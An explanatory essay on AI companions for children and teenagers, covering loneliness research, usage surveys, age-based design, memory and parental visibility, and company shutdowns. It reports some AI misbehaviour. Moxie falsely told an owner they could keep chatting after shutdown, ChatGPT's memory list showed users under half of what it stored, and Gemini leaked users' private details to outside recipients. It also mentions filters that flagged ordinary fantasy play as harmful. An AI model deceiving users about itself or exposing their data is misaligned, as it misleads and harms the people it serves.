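A thirteen-year-old who stays in with a companion may miss more than a nine-year-old who skips a game of soccer to do the same, because friends begin to trust each other with secrets at around thirteen. In ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), a researcher named Ha calls such moments of connection "little building blocks" of later relationships. A teenager who confides only in a machine has few of these moments. But a shy teenager might also use a companion to work out what to say to a classmate before talking to them.

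### Displacement, compensation and rehearsal

According to the displacement hypothesis, using a companion causes friendships to shrink. EducationHQ reports that Ha and colleagues worry most about teenagers who talk to an AI to avoid a difficult conversation with a friend, a parent or a partner. If the hypothesis is right, a teenager with ordinary friendships who starts using a companion should see less of those friends some months later, and more of them again after stopping.

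According to the compensation hypothesis, loneliness comes before companion use. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026), a survey of teenagers in three countries, quotes a thirteen-year-old boy in Brazil who said he asked an AI about his feelings because "my parents work a lot and I don't have friends." If compensation is the full explanation, users were already lonelier than non-users before their first conversation, and taking the companion away would not bring them friends.

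If the hopeful hypothesis, rehearsal, is right, teenagers who practice with a companion should later have more contact with people, or handle it better, when the companion is not there to help. In the same survey, a fourteen-year-old French boy who had fallen out with a friend asked an AI for advice, and it told him to talk to the friend.

All three could be true of different teenagers, or of one teenager at different times. In the vicious circle that Prinstein described to the Senate, a rejected teenager retreats to a chatbot, which is compensation, and then misses the practice that friendships require, which is displacement and leads to more rejection.

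### How many teenagers use AI for company

The most quoted figure is that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion. It comes from a survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 that Common Sense Media ran in April and May 2025, and which Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, describe. The survey counted ChatGPT as a companion if a teenager used it like one, for example to chat about the day. Many of the 72% were hardly looking for company. When asked how they used or viewed companions, 46% of all the teenagers said as a tool or program, and 33% gave at least one social use:

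| Use of companions, spring 2025 | Share of all teenagers |
|---|---|
| Practicing conversation or social skills | 18% |
| Emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| Role-play or imaginative scenarios | 12% |
| As a friend or best friend | 9% |
| Romance or flirting | 8% |

Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers that autumn about chatbots in general. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% used them, but only 16% had done so for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts use for emotional support at about 20% among young adults, so teenagers do not stand out in this respect.

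The newest figures by age come from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children in March 2026. It reports personal uses as percentages of the children who use AI, and the table converts them to percentages of all children.

| Have ever, by March 2026 | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any AI, including search summaries | 81% | 89% | 92% |
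| Used a chatbot | 58% | 71% | 77% |
| Used AI to practice conversations or social skills | 28% | 36% | 46% |
| Used AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 23% | 35% | 44% |

The figure in the last row is far above Pew's 12%, probably because a teenager who once asked a chatbot about an argument has discussed a personal problem but may not think of it as emotional support. Regular use is rarer, with about 11% of all the children discussing their feelings with an AI at least once a week. Asked whom they would go to first about feelings, 56% said a trusted adult, 32% a friend and only 5% a chatbot.

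Most teenagers use AI, a large minority have told it something personal, and perhaps one in ten does so regularly. None of these surveys asked whether the teenager had kept one companion for years.

Robb and Mann also found that 80% of companion users spent more time with friends than with companions, 13% spent about equal time with each, and 6% spent more with companions. This is good news, but it doesn't rule out companions replacing some of the time teenagers spend with friends. A boy who used to spend ten hours a week with friends, and now spends eight with them and two with a companion, would be among the 80%.

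### One survey result, three possible causes

Researchers keep finding in surveys that lonely teenagers use AI more. Imagine 200 teenagers, half of whom start using an AI companion in October. In March a researcher asks all of them whether they are lonely, and 40 of the 100 users and 20 of the 100 non-users say yes. Because twice as many users are lonely, a newspaper reports that companions isolate teenagers.

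That could be what happened. Perhaps only 20 of the future users were lonely in September, the same number as in the other group, and 20 more drifted away from their friends over the winter. But perhaps 40 were already lonely in September, and the companion made no difference. The result could even be the same if companions helped. Perhaps 60 of the future users were lonely in September, because lonely teenagers were keener to try a companion, and practice with it then helped 20 of them make friends.

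| Explanation | Users lonely in September | Others lonely in September | Users lonely in March | Others lonely in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Compensation | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Rehearsal, with lonelier teenagers starting first | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Nobody could distinguish these using only the March answers, but the September answers would make it possible if the researcher collected them before anyone had a companion.

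Even two surveys can mislead. Suppose a girl changes schools in November, loses touch with her friends, downloads a companion in December and is lonely in March. The companion would seem to have replaced her friends, although the move caused both the loneliness and the download. More frequent surveys would show the order of events. They would also let researchers check whether a teenager sees friends less after weeks of using the companion more than they normally do. *Within-person reciprocal associations among physical activity, loneliness, and social anxiety in adolescence* makes this kind of comparison using four rounds of data on Chinese teenagers, because conventional methods confuse lasting differences between people with changes in one person. The study is about exercise, but its method would also work well for studying companions.

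Random assignment would give the clearest answer. Few ethics boards would let researchers give an unrestricted companion to a lonely twelve-year-old, but a company could randomly choose half of its existing teenage users and, after each conversation, suggest that they message a friend. It could then ask both halves how often they had seen friends. This would be cheap, but it would test only one feature rather than companions as a whole.

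### What lonely teenagers report

In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of children who used AI every day felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. The comparison includes every kind of AI, so a boy who reads AI search summaries for his homework every day is a daily user. Older children use AI more, and if they are also lonelier, age would explain some of the gap.

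The questions about personal use are more relevant. Among AI users who found it hard to make friends, 48% had discussed feelings or problems with an AI and 47% had practiced conversations with one. Among those who didn't find it hard at all, the figures were 31% and 37%. Compensation would produce this difference, but as the example shows, so could displacement or rehearsal.

Bickham and colleagues surveyed about 2,850 chatbot users aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France in late 2025. In the American sample, 57% of daily users said their chatbot helped them feel less lonely, compared with 27% of less frequent users. But 65% of the daily users found talking to it easier or more comfortable than talking to a real person, compared with 36% of the others. Feeling less lonely and avoiding people may well go together, since a teenager who feels better after talking to a chatbot has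 less reason to call anyone.

Some of the survey's other numbers look too high to take literally. For example, nearly half of the American daily users agreed that they thought of their chatbot as a real person. People tend to agree with survey statements, and some of these teenagers may have meant only that the chatbot talks like a person.

The same survey provides some evidence that chatbots don't simply replace parents and friends. Of the American teenagers who had asked a chatbot for personal advice, 72% had also asked a parent about the same subject and 68% had asked a friend.

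The main evidence for rehearsal is that 39% of the companion users in Robb and Mann's survey said they had used in real life skills they practiced with a companion, most often ways of starting a conversation. This figure is shaky because it amounts to about 28% of all teenagers surveyed, yet only 18% said they used companions for conversation or social practice. Some may have counted skills they picked up while role-playing, and others may have overstated their use of the skills. Survey results also differ on who benefits. Girls were more likely than boys to report using such skills in Robb and Mann's survey (45% to 34%), while in Bickham and colleagues' American sample boys were more likely to say that chatbots help them build social skills (43% to 32%). Neither survey included reports from friends or teachers on whether the teenager had become easier to talk to.

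### Following adults for a year

The best longitudinal studies followed adults. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to characters made by other users, and followed up with 439 of them about a year later. The users were 18 or older, with a median age of 27 at the start.

The people who used the chatbots most intensively at the start were more likely to be using them for companionship a year later, even after accounting for how much they had initially sought companionship. A teenager who starts using a companion for games may also come to use it for company, so its maker should not assume that the teenager will keep using it only for entertainment.

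People who were still heavily involved after a year reported very slightly lower well-being. For someone whose use at the start was well above average (by one standard deviation), the researchers' model implies that continued heavy use lowered well-being a year later by 0.03 standard deviations. On a test scored like an IQ test, that would be less than half a point.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the link mainly to displacement, because heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and those who did had lower well-being. But they asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they know that heavy users saw fewer people that year, but not whether those users had seen more people the year before. Their study shares this weakness with the March survey in the example.

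*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When people used social chatbots more, they later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly reduce their sense of connection. Together the two results resemble Prinstein's circle, though the analyses were exploratory and, according to the abstract, should be interpreted with caution.

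*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students, who are probably closer to teenagers in age, three times over a short period. Those who felt more supported by chatbots became slightly less lonely, but they also became more anxious about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness later. The article warns that these links over time do not prove that the chatbots caused either change.

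The case that companions displace friends is therefore modest for adults and weaker still for teenagers. Adults have usually formed some friendships before they start using a companion. A twelve-year-old is still learning how to make friends, so the same amount of use could do more harm. It could also do less harm, because school requires teenagers to spend five days a week with people their own age.

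### Three weeks with Replika

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games for three weeks, which avoids the problem of whether companion use or social difficulties came first. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes the results for the 183 participants. Chatting with the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with people. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

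This result is evidence against the idea that companions isolate everyone who uses them. But participants who wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a greater effect on their dealings with people, so the overall result may hide differences between users. The participants were also presumably adults who chatted because a researcher had asked them to, a very different situation from that of a fifteen-year-old who opens an app at midnight after a breakup.

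### Who prefers a chatbot that talks like a friend

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, and showed them two conversations between a student and a chatbot. In both, the student's group had ignored their ideas for a school project, and the chatbot encouraged the student to raise this with the group. The conversations were almost the same length, and the researchers varied their order.

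In one, the chatbot talked like a friend. It said it hated what had happened and that it cared, and it added, "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the other, it was open about being a machine. It said that AI does not experience feelings and that many students feel left out in such situations.

Among the 253 adolescents who preferred one chatbot or liked both equally, 67% preferred the friend-like one, 14% the openly artificial one, and 19% liked both. Another 27 did not want to chat with either. Parents choosing for their children were more cautious, but 53% also preferred the friend-like chatbot.

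Adolescents rated the friend-like chatbot as more human, more likable and more trustworthy, and felt emotionally closer to it (3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.8). Kim and colleagues report that the two chatbots seemed similarly helpful, which would mean that a company could stop presenting its chatbot as a friend without making it seem less helpful. That conclusion is less certain because the average helpfulness scores were 4.29 and 3.88, a wider gap than the one for trust, although only the gap for trust was reliable after statistical adjustment.

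Adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot had worse family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the openly artificial one or liked both. They also had worse peer relationships than those who liked both, and reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the openly artificial chatbot. Depression did not differ significantly.

Kim and colleagues describe the first group as socially and emotionally vulnerable, but its average scores were close to normal. On scales where the typical child scores 50 and about two-thirds of children score between 40 and 60, the group averaged 47 for family relationships and 51 for anxiety. The group that preferred the openly artificial chatbot was calmer than the typical child, with an average anxiety score of 45, and contained only about 35 children. So the experiment doesn't show that liking friendly chatbots,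 as most children this age do, is a warning sign.

The finding does fit compensation, since children with less support at home were more drawn to a chatbot that offered support. But the participants only read about someone else's conversation, so the experiment cannot show whether the friend-like style makes anyone dependent or keeps them from their friends.

In an interview with Children and Screens, Kim said that some participants had found the friend-like chatbot "too creepy" or thought it was trying too hard. She would make the openly artificial style the default unless there was a strong need for something else. But the openly artificial chatbot was also rather stiff, with remarks about what "research shows". Some children may have rejected it for its stiffness rather than for admitting it was a machine. The obvious next test is a chatbot that responds warmly and shows interest in the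 child but claims no feelings of its own. It might say, "Being ignored like that hurts. What was your idea?"

### What young users do on Character.AI

Most of this research starts from an adult's question about whether teenagers are lonely. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) instead examines what young users say to each other, using the discussions of 4,172 people on Character.AI's official server on the chat platform Discord. Half were aged 13 to 17, 62% were female or non-binary, and 59% had made their own characters.

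Blake and colleagues group what these users wanted into three kinds of engagement: restoration (managing emotions), exploration (creative experiments) and transformation (working on one's identity). They also sort the characters into seven types, called the Soother, Narrator, Trickster, Icon, Dark Soul, Proxy and Mirror. The Soother sounds like what most people imagine a companion to be, but the Trickster and Narrator have more in common with a game or a novel. Blake and colleagues argue that researchers miss much of this because they picture young people looking for a best friend, when many treat the chatbot as a game, an interactive diary or a way of coping.

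Among these users, a teenager who spends an evening with a character may have given up a book or a video game rather than time with friends, which is the loss critics fear. These users also discussed their characters with other people. Some teenagers evidently find company by talking about a chatbot with someone else, much as the fifth-graders in Japan passed around Robovie's secrets.

The sample is made up of enthusiasts, though. A public server might never attract someone who had stopped seeing friends and talked to one character all night, or someone who had tried Character.AI once and got bored. People may also say less about loneliness in a forum than in private. The study doesn't show what became of users' friendships, only what users discussed.

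Figures from the company need more caution. Blake and colleagues cite the company's statement that users average 75 minutes a day on the site, and a co-founder's estimate of about two hours. A company that wants investors has reason to present long sessions as success, and neither figure measures how long a typical fourteen-year-old stays. Character.AI has also changed since the study, ending open-ended chat for minors in November 2025.

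### Identity, romance and sex

A twelve-year-old may try on an identity by playing a vampire or a detective, while a seventeen-year-old may be deciding whether to keep a religion, whom to date or whether to leave home. A companion can help with both if it lets the teenager try out an idea without holding them to it the next day. It should ask what the teenager thinks before offering a view, because a confident answer could easily settle a question that the teenager ought to work out over months, partly by arguing with other people.

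The questions also become more adult. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, the share of AI users who had asked about their health or body rose from 42% at ages 9 to 12 to 75% at 16 and 17. Trust seems to fall with age. Robb and Mann found that 27% of those aged 13 and 14 trusted companions' advice quite a bit or completely, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. So a companion needs to be most careful about sounding certain with younger users, even though they ask fewer hard questions.

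Scientific American points out that adolescents are naturally interested in romance and sexuality, and that companions can make a user feel liked or even loved. At twelve this may mean a crush and a lot of worry about what is normal. By seventeen many teenagers have had a relationship or want one. A companion can explain what consent means, help a thirteen-year-old decide how to ask someone to a dance, or listen to a sixteen-year-old after a breakup. It can give a seventeen-year-old fuller answers about contraception than it would give a twelve-year-old. If it refused to discuss sex at all, teenagers would turn to worse sources.

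An AI companion should never take part in sexual role-play or act as a girlfriend or boyfriend with anyone under 18, even inside a story. An artificial partner has no wishes that a teenager must notice or respect, so it prepares them poorly for a relationship with a person who can say no. The companion should also never claim to be in love or jealous, or ask for intimate pictures. These limits rest on judgment rather than experiments, and no one should test them experimentally.

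### When a teenager is in danger

Robb and Mann cite the case of a fourteen-year-old boy who had become emotionally attached to an AI companion and died by suicide. According to Blake and colleagues, the young person in the 2024 lawsuit against Character.AI had been role-playing a fantasy, speaking both to a character and as one, and the conversations had turned deeply personal. A system that only continues the story can miss when the teenager stops pretending.

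A system can also err by being too cautious. Blake and colleagues cite automated filters that labeled ordinary fantasy games as harmful. A companion that reacts to every fictional death with a warning will teach teenagers to ignore its warnings. When a story turns to self-harm and could be about the user, the companion should stop role-playing and ask, "Is this about the story, or about you?"

If the teenager is thinking about suicide, the companion should say so in plain words, ask whether they are in danger now, and give them the number of a crisis line. It should urge them to go to an adult who is nearby. Robb and Mann want companies to connect such users to professional help immediately, and not rely on AI-generated replies. The companion should not return to the role-play that evening, and it should never do any of the following, at 12 or at 17:

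- describe ways of self-harm
- agree that the user is worthless or would be better off dead
- pose as a therapist
- advise hiding the danger from everyone

Current chatbots do this unevenly. Among children who had discussed feelings or problems with an AI, 39% told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had given them information about mental health support. Not all of the others needed it, but even among the lonelier children the figure was only 48%. A companion also can't assume an adult will find out when something goes wrong. Of the children who said a chatbot had shown or told them something that wasn't OK for their age, only a third had told a trusted adult.

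### A companion from 11 to 14

For early adolescents, the evidence supports a companion that is warm, says openly that it is a machine, and treats practice conversations as preparation for real ones. Kim's experiment shows that this age group is strongly drawn to promises such as "I'm always here", so a company should leave out such promises even though they would make the companion more popular.

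As with a younger child, the companion can help a twelve-year-old girl who sits alone at lunch choose one person to approach and practice what to say. But if she has practiced ten times without approaching anyone, she is probably putting it off, and the companion should tell her she is ready to try. If it goes badly, the companion should comfort her before suggesting another plan.

How long loneliness lasts matters at this age. *Loneliness patterns across time and subsequent risk of psychotic experiences* used data on 3,171 young people in Tokyo. Those who were lonely at both 12 and 14 were more likely at 16 to report psychotic experiences, such as hearing voices, and the findings for depression and anxiety were generally similar. Those who were lonely at 12 but not at 14 had no higher risk. The study was not about AI, and it cannot prove that loneliness was the cause. But it suggests that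 a companion could do harm if it made a child comfortable enough to stay lonely for two years, even if its company could be harmless for a few bad weeks. When a child has had no friend for a month or so, the companion should help them ask a parent, teacher or club leader for help finding one.

### A companion from 14 to 18

The companion can leave more decisions to older teenagers. It can talk through a quarrel from both sides, help draft an apology, or play the manager in a practice job interview. It doesn't need to turn every conversation toward friends, which a seventeen-year-old with plenty of them would find tiresome. Teenagers who mostly want to write stories should be able to write them without the companion bringing up their social lives.

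The companion should speak up if a sixteen-year-old who used to talk about friends stops mentioning anyone. It should also speak up if he says it is easier than his girlfriend. It could answer, "I'm easier because I never need anything from you," and then ask what he and his girlfriend had argued about. He may have good reasons for leaving her, and the companion shouldn't decide that for him, but it also shouldn't benefit from the comparison.

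Nobody has shown that practice with a companion leads to more or better friendships, so the evidence doesn't justify selling one to teenagers as a way to make friends. Nor does it justify telling parents that an hour a week with one will make their child lose friends. Parents who want to know how a companion is affecting their own teenager's friendships can learn more from whether friends still call, and whether the teenager still goes out to meet them, than from hours on the app.

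## What a companion should remember, whom it should tell, and how it should end

A sixteen-year-old who tells a companion about a breakup may have told it about wetting the bed ten years earlier. Somebody has to decide three things that hardly come up with a toy that lasts a few months: whether the companion should still have a record of the bed-wetting, whether a parent can read about the breakup, and what happens to the teenager if the company closes.

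### What being remembered does for a child

*Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship* (Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks, 2022) tested a robot's use of memory with 46 Dutch children, nearly all aged 8 to 10. Each child talked with a robot called Hero five times over two months. With about half of them, Hero used the child's name, repeated a secret handshake they had made up together, and brought up things the child had said before, with lines such as "I know you like sheep." With the others, Hero made similar remarks that needed no memory.

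The two groups felt equally close to Hero after the third conversation. By the fifth, closeness had fallen to 3.95 out of 5 among children whose robot remembered them and to 3.41 among the others. The children whose robot remembered them were also more eager to continue. They did not tell Hero more about themselves, but it asked about things like favorite foods, which gave them little opportunity to confide.

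*Back to School* (Ligthart, De Droog and colleagues, 2024) later tested a much longer absence. Children had three math lessons with a robot in one week and a fourth lesson nine months later, which 113 of them completed. Some children had a robot with a memory, which did their secret handshake at the reunion and listed five of their interests. The typical child in this group rated the relationship at 3.8 out of 4 both before and after the break. Among children who had a robot without a memory, the typical rating fell from 3.8 to 3.6. The difference between the groups after the break was only just statistically significant, so memory helped the relationship a little at most.

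A child may also feel known by a companion that remembers very little. The forgetful robot said "nice to see you again" to everyone, and about a fifth of the interviewed children who had met it wrongly believed it had remembered their name, their interests or the handshake.

Younger children may not want a robot to mention past conversations. Leite, Pereira and Lehman, in *Persistent Memory in Repeated Child-Robot Conversations*, had 67 children aged 4 to 10 talk four times with a robot during an hour of play. The older children showed more pleasure when the robot referred to their earlier conversations, while the younger ones showed more when it didn't. An hour of play is weak evidence about a companion kept for years, but the result gives a maker no reason to collect a preschooler's history for the sake of friendship.

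In these experiments the robots remembered favorite colors, animals and games for at most nine months. We don't know whether a teenager would welcome a companion that remembered ten years of worries.

### The case for forgetting

Nine months was long enough for some of the robot's information to go out of date. About 60% of the math problems in the fourth lesson used answers children had given in the first three, such as their favorite animal. Children had found these personalized problems more interesting than standard ones before the break, but not after it. Ligthart and colleagues suspect that the children's interests had changed, or that some had never cared much about the animal they named.

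When a girl is fifteen, her companion may still rely on what it recorded about her at six. If it brings up her love of horses, she can laugh about it. A record that she is bad at math is more serious, because the companion may keep offering her easier problems without her ever finding out why. Relatives hold outdated views too, but she can see when her aunt treats her like a child and argue with her about it.

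In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 American adults who had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten. They sorted the information into 15 categories. Some, such as health and money, appear in most privacy laws. Others, such as loneliness and shame, low self-esteem, and trouble with friends or colleagues, cover much of what a thirteen-year-old might tell a companion. The survey included no children, and it can't show how common the wish is because it recruited only people who had wanted something forgotten.

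### Three ways to build a memory

A maker could keep everything, summarize conversations and let the details expire, or let the child decide what stays. The table shows three things a child said at six and what might remain of each at fifteen.

| Said at six | Keep everything | Summarize and expire | Let the child edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I wet the bed." | Still there | Gone, unless a summary says "anxious child" | Gone, if the child finds it and deletion works |
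| "Peanuts make me sick." | Still there | Perhaps gone, because the child said it only once | Still there, unless the child deletes it by mistake |
| A long story about a dragon | Every word | "Liked dragons" | As much as the child wants |

**Keeping everything** means the companion never forgets the allergy or the dragon, but it leaves a company holding a record of an entire childhood, and families may not be able to see how much is there. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited five AI products, including ChatGPT and the companion app Replika, using invented adults with 83 personal details each. ChatGPT stored 81% of the details from ordinary conversation without being asked to remember anything, but the list of memories it showed the user contained only 40% of all the details. A parent who checked such a list would miss about half of what the product had stored.

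**Summarizing and expiring** memories is closer to how people remember. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes software that forgets memories based on their age, how often it uses them, or their importance. If a memory's weight halves every year, it has 1/512 of its original weight after nine years. That is fine for a memory of wetting the bed but dangerous for a peanut allergy. Forgetting by use could lose the allergy too, since nobody mentions it every week. Forgetting by importance would keep it, but the software would have to judge what is important in a child's life. Summaries are also risky, because a label such as "anxious" can outlast the bad month that prompted it.

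**Letting the child edit** the companion's memory suits a teenager who wants some control, but a five-year-old can't do it, and a frightened ten-year-old might delete the only record of something an adult needed to know. Deletion is also unreliable. After Jarin and colleagues deleted everything they could, ChatGPT still revealed personal details in about 18% of test answers, Replika in 15% and Claude in 2%. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) offers a way to test deletion by running each conversation twice, with and without a request to forget, so that a system gets no credit for forgetting something it never stored. A product for children should pass a test like this before it offers a delete button.

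Xu and colleagues built a tool that avoids some of this work. The user chooses categories in advance, and the tool keeps any conversation that touches on them out of the AI's long-term memory, though the AI can still use it to answer at the time. By default, all 15 categories are on and a protected conversation disappears after 24 hours. Fifteen adults who tried the tool found it easier to use and more trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards.

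For a child, those defaults could hide a pattern, because a companion that forgets each lonely evening cannot notice twenty in a row. It could keep the date and the word "lonely" for a few months, and forget what the child said.

A mixture of the three designs would probably work best. Parents would enter allergies, medicines and emergency contacts on a separate page that never expires. The companion would delete conversations within days, except for stories the child wants to keep. It would forget an interest after a year unless the child confirmed it, so it might ask, "You used to like horses. Do you still?" Ligthart and colleagues recommend this kind of check, especially after a long break. The companion would store no judgments about the child's character. From about nine, a child could review the memories with a parent once a year, and at thirteen could take over the review or start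 again with an empty memory. Apart from the check on old interests, these rules come from reasoning about children, and no one has tried them on a child who has grown up with a companion.

### What parents should be able to see

In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), children often gave a robot at home fuller answers than they gave their parents. The researchers worry that children who tell a robot about their day will talk less to their families. The companion's reports to parents could help if they started conversations instead of replacing them. For example, "She built a volcano today. Ask her what went wrong" is more useful to a father than a transcript of what she told the robot.

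With a toddler, parents should see and hear everything, since they are responsible for every part of the child's day. A seventeen-year-old has a reasonable claim to keep most conversations private, as with a diary or a phone call to a friend. The stages between might look like this:

| Age | What parents see | What the child knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Everything, and a parent is present | Nothing yet |
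| 3 to 6 | Everything | "Your mom and dad can hear what we say." |
| 6 to 11 | Topics and time spent, with full conversations if there is a specific worry | That parents can look, and when they have |
| 11 to 14 | Time spent and safety alerts | What triggers an alert, before confiding anything |
| 14 to 18 | Safety alerts only | The same, and who receives the alert |

Adolescent medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades. In the United States, doctors who treat teenagers often explain to the patient and parent together what will stay private and what can't, then ask the parent to leave the room for part of the visit. The usual exceptions to privacy are a serious danger to the patient or someone else, and abuse, which doctors must report by law. Rules on matters such as contraception differ by state. Doctors also encourage teenagers to tell their parents important things themselves,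 and try to tell the patient before breaking a confidence. They offer this privacy because they think a teenager who expects a parent to hear everything will leave out what matters most, or stop coming.

The analogy with a doctor is imperfect. Doctors have years of training, can lose their license, and see the teenager perhaps once a year. A companion may hear from the teenager every night, its maker may profit from the conversations, and it can mistake a vampire story for a threat. But a companion can easily do as doctors do and explain the exceptions to confidentiality before the child shares a first secret. It could go through them with parent and child together around the child's eleventh birthday.

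The companion should make the same exceptions as the doctor, and also make one when an adult is pursuing the child sexually. It should tell the teenager that it is sending an alert, unless that would increase the danger. The hardest case is a child who is afraid of a parent, because an alert to that parent could make things worse. The family could name a second adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counselor, but a violent parent might name an ally. The companion's maker therefore also needs trained people who can read such an alert and contact child protection services.

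What a child tells a companion at thirteen should stay under the privacy rules that applied then. Otherwise, a parent who turned on full access two years later could read things the child had confided on a promise of privacy.

Current software may not be able to keep such a promise. Jarin and colleagues warn that on a shared account, one person may be able to retrieve what another has said, even after deletion. A brother who borrowed the companion could ask what his sister had told it about him. In a test designed to provoke leaks, they had Google's Gemini send emails for invented users, and 59 of 83 personal details about them reached an outside recipient at least once. The details included heavy drinking and a family's rejection of a son who had come out as gay. Until a maker can prevent this, a teenager's companion should not have access to email, and it should warn the teenager that what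 they tell it may not stay private.

### How Moxie ended

Moxie was a 15-inch robot with an animated face, made by the company Embodied for children aged 5 to 10. It cost $799 and relied on a language model that ran on remote servers. In the week of December 10, 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing and that every Moxie would probably stop working within days (Axios, *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters*, December 10, 2024).

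Parents learned the details from Embodied's *Closing FAQs*. An investor had withdrawn at the last minute. Embodied offered no refunds, though if someone bought the company, it would try to give priority to people who had bought a robot in the previous 30 days. Nobody would be available to answer questions after the shutdown. Embodied promised to delete the personal data it held unless it found a buyer, in which case the new owner would receive the data and decide how to use them. It also provided a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children.

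Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes online videos of children crying as their parents told them about Moxie's shutdown. Parents are more likely to film and post a tearful goodbye than an indifferent reaction, so the videos can't show how most children reacted. In one video, an owner named Heather, apparently an adult, asked Moxie whether she should keep it on her shelf after the shutdown. Moxie said yes, because "that way we can keep chatting and have fun together," which was false. A six-year-old who heard this might have waited weeks for the robot to speak.

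The makers of the robot Jibo had handled this part better a few years earlier, when they had the robots tell their owners about the coming shutdown. But *Goodnight, Sweet Bot* quotes a letter to Jibo from an owner's eight-year-old granddaughter, who wrote, "If I had enough money you and your company would be saved." Even an honest announcement can leave a child feeling that she should have helped.

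Embodied had told parents that Moxie could not run without the company's servers. Within weeks, former Embodied engineers had built OpenMoxie, software that let a family run the robot from a home computer. Humphrey's *What Happens When Robots Die?* reports that it kept the basic features working. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told owners to install an update before the company's servers closed, by January 30 at the latest, and referred questions to a Reddit forum. So keeping Moxie running depended on a parent who saw the message in time and could set up a server. Because Embodied had promised to delete personal data, families could not count on the robot still knowing their child.

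Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, note that companies carefully design a child's first days with a robot but pay far less attention to the last. When Moxie's service ended, much of the work of handling the ending fell to parents. For *I don’t Want You to Die* (2025), researchers asked 72 Americans who was responsible for the children's distress. The participants divided responsibility among the company, its developers, parents and government. They disagreed sharply about whether the service should have continued, and some thought it encouraged an unhealthy dependence.

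### Character.AI and its younger users

Character.AI closed only part of its service, and it gave more notice. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would limit users under 18 to two hours a day and then end their open-ended chats by November 25. The company was responding to concern about harm, including a lawsuit over the death of a fourteen-year-old, so a long delay would also have carried risks.

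*Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), a commentary in Psychiatric Times, reports that young users filled forums with panic and grief about "losing the only 'person' who listens." It cites no study of these users, and nobody seems to have published one. Blake and colleagues collected forum discussions, but did so before the change. Many of the young users the commentary describes had probably created their own characters, and so lost something they had made as well as someone to talk to.

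Researchers missed a chance to compare seventeen-year-olds, who lost the chats, with eighteen-year-olds who used them just as much and could keep them. Studying both groups before and after November would have shown whether losing a companion made teenagers lonelier or sent them back to their friends, without anyone having to assign a companion to a child.

A companion's personality can also disappear while the app still works. Blake and colleagues mention that after an update to Replika, users said their companion had had a "lobotomy". Over fifteen years, a maker would replace the underlying model many times. Before each change, the maker should test whether the new version still sounds like the old one, and tell the child if it doesn't.

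### Endings chosen by the child, the parent or the company

Parting with a companion is probably easiest for children who choose to do it themselves. Most children give up imaginary friends without help, and most of the families who kept a reading robot for four years gave it a new role once the lessons were too easy. Neither case is quite like a companion that can talk a child into staying. To leave the choice with the child, a company would have to let the child leave without asking why, sending reminders or offering a reward for coming back, even where the law doesn't require an easy exit.

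The best evidence on how children cope when a parent removes a companion comes from the Qrobot trial. The autistic children in it coped fairly well, but they had known the robot for three months at most. A parent who removes a companion after eight years should expect more protest, and should tell the child beforehand why and when it will go. A fourteen-year-old whose companion vanished overnight might hide the next one. But if the companion has encouraged self-harm or sexual talk, the parent should remove it that day and explain afterwards.

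When a company closes, every child loses their companion at the same time, including a child whose parents are divorcing that week. The evidence on how children react consists of videos, forum posts and letters, which show that some children grieve, but not how many or for how long.

### A planned farewell

Before the first sale, the maker should set aside enough money to run the companion's servers for several months after it stops selling. It should also keep a tested version that can run at home. Popular Science reported that consumer groups asked American regulators in 2024 to look into products that stop working when a company withdraws its software, and argued that companies should guarantee a minimum period of support. A home version seems possible even for a talking robot, since a few engineers made one, OpenMoxie, in a hurry.

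Parents should learn that the companion is ending about two weeks before the child does, so that they have time to prepare. They then tell the child, and the companion gives the same explanation whenever the child asks. It finishes the stories already under way without starting new ones. Its sessions get shorter, and the last one is marked on the calendar.

| Age | What the companion might say |
|---|---|
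| 5 | "Saturday is our last day. After that I won't talk anymore. You didn't do anything wrong." |
| 9 | "The company that runs me is closing. It isn't your job to fix it. Which of our stories do you want to keep?" |
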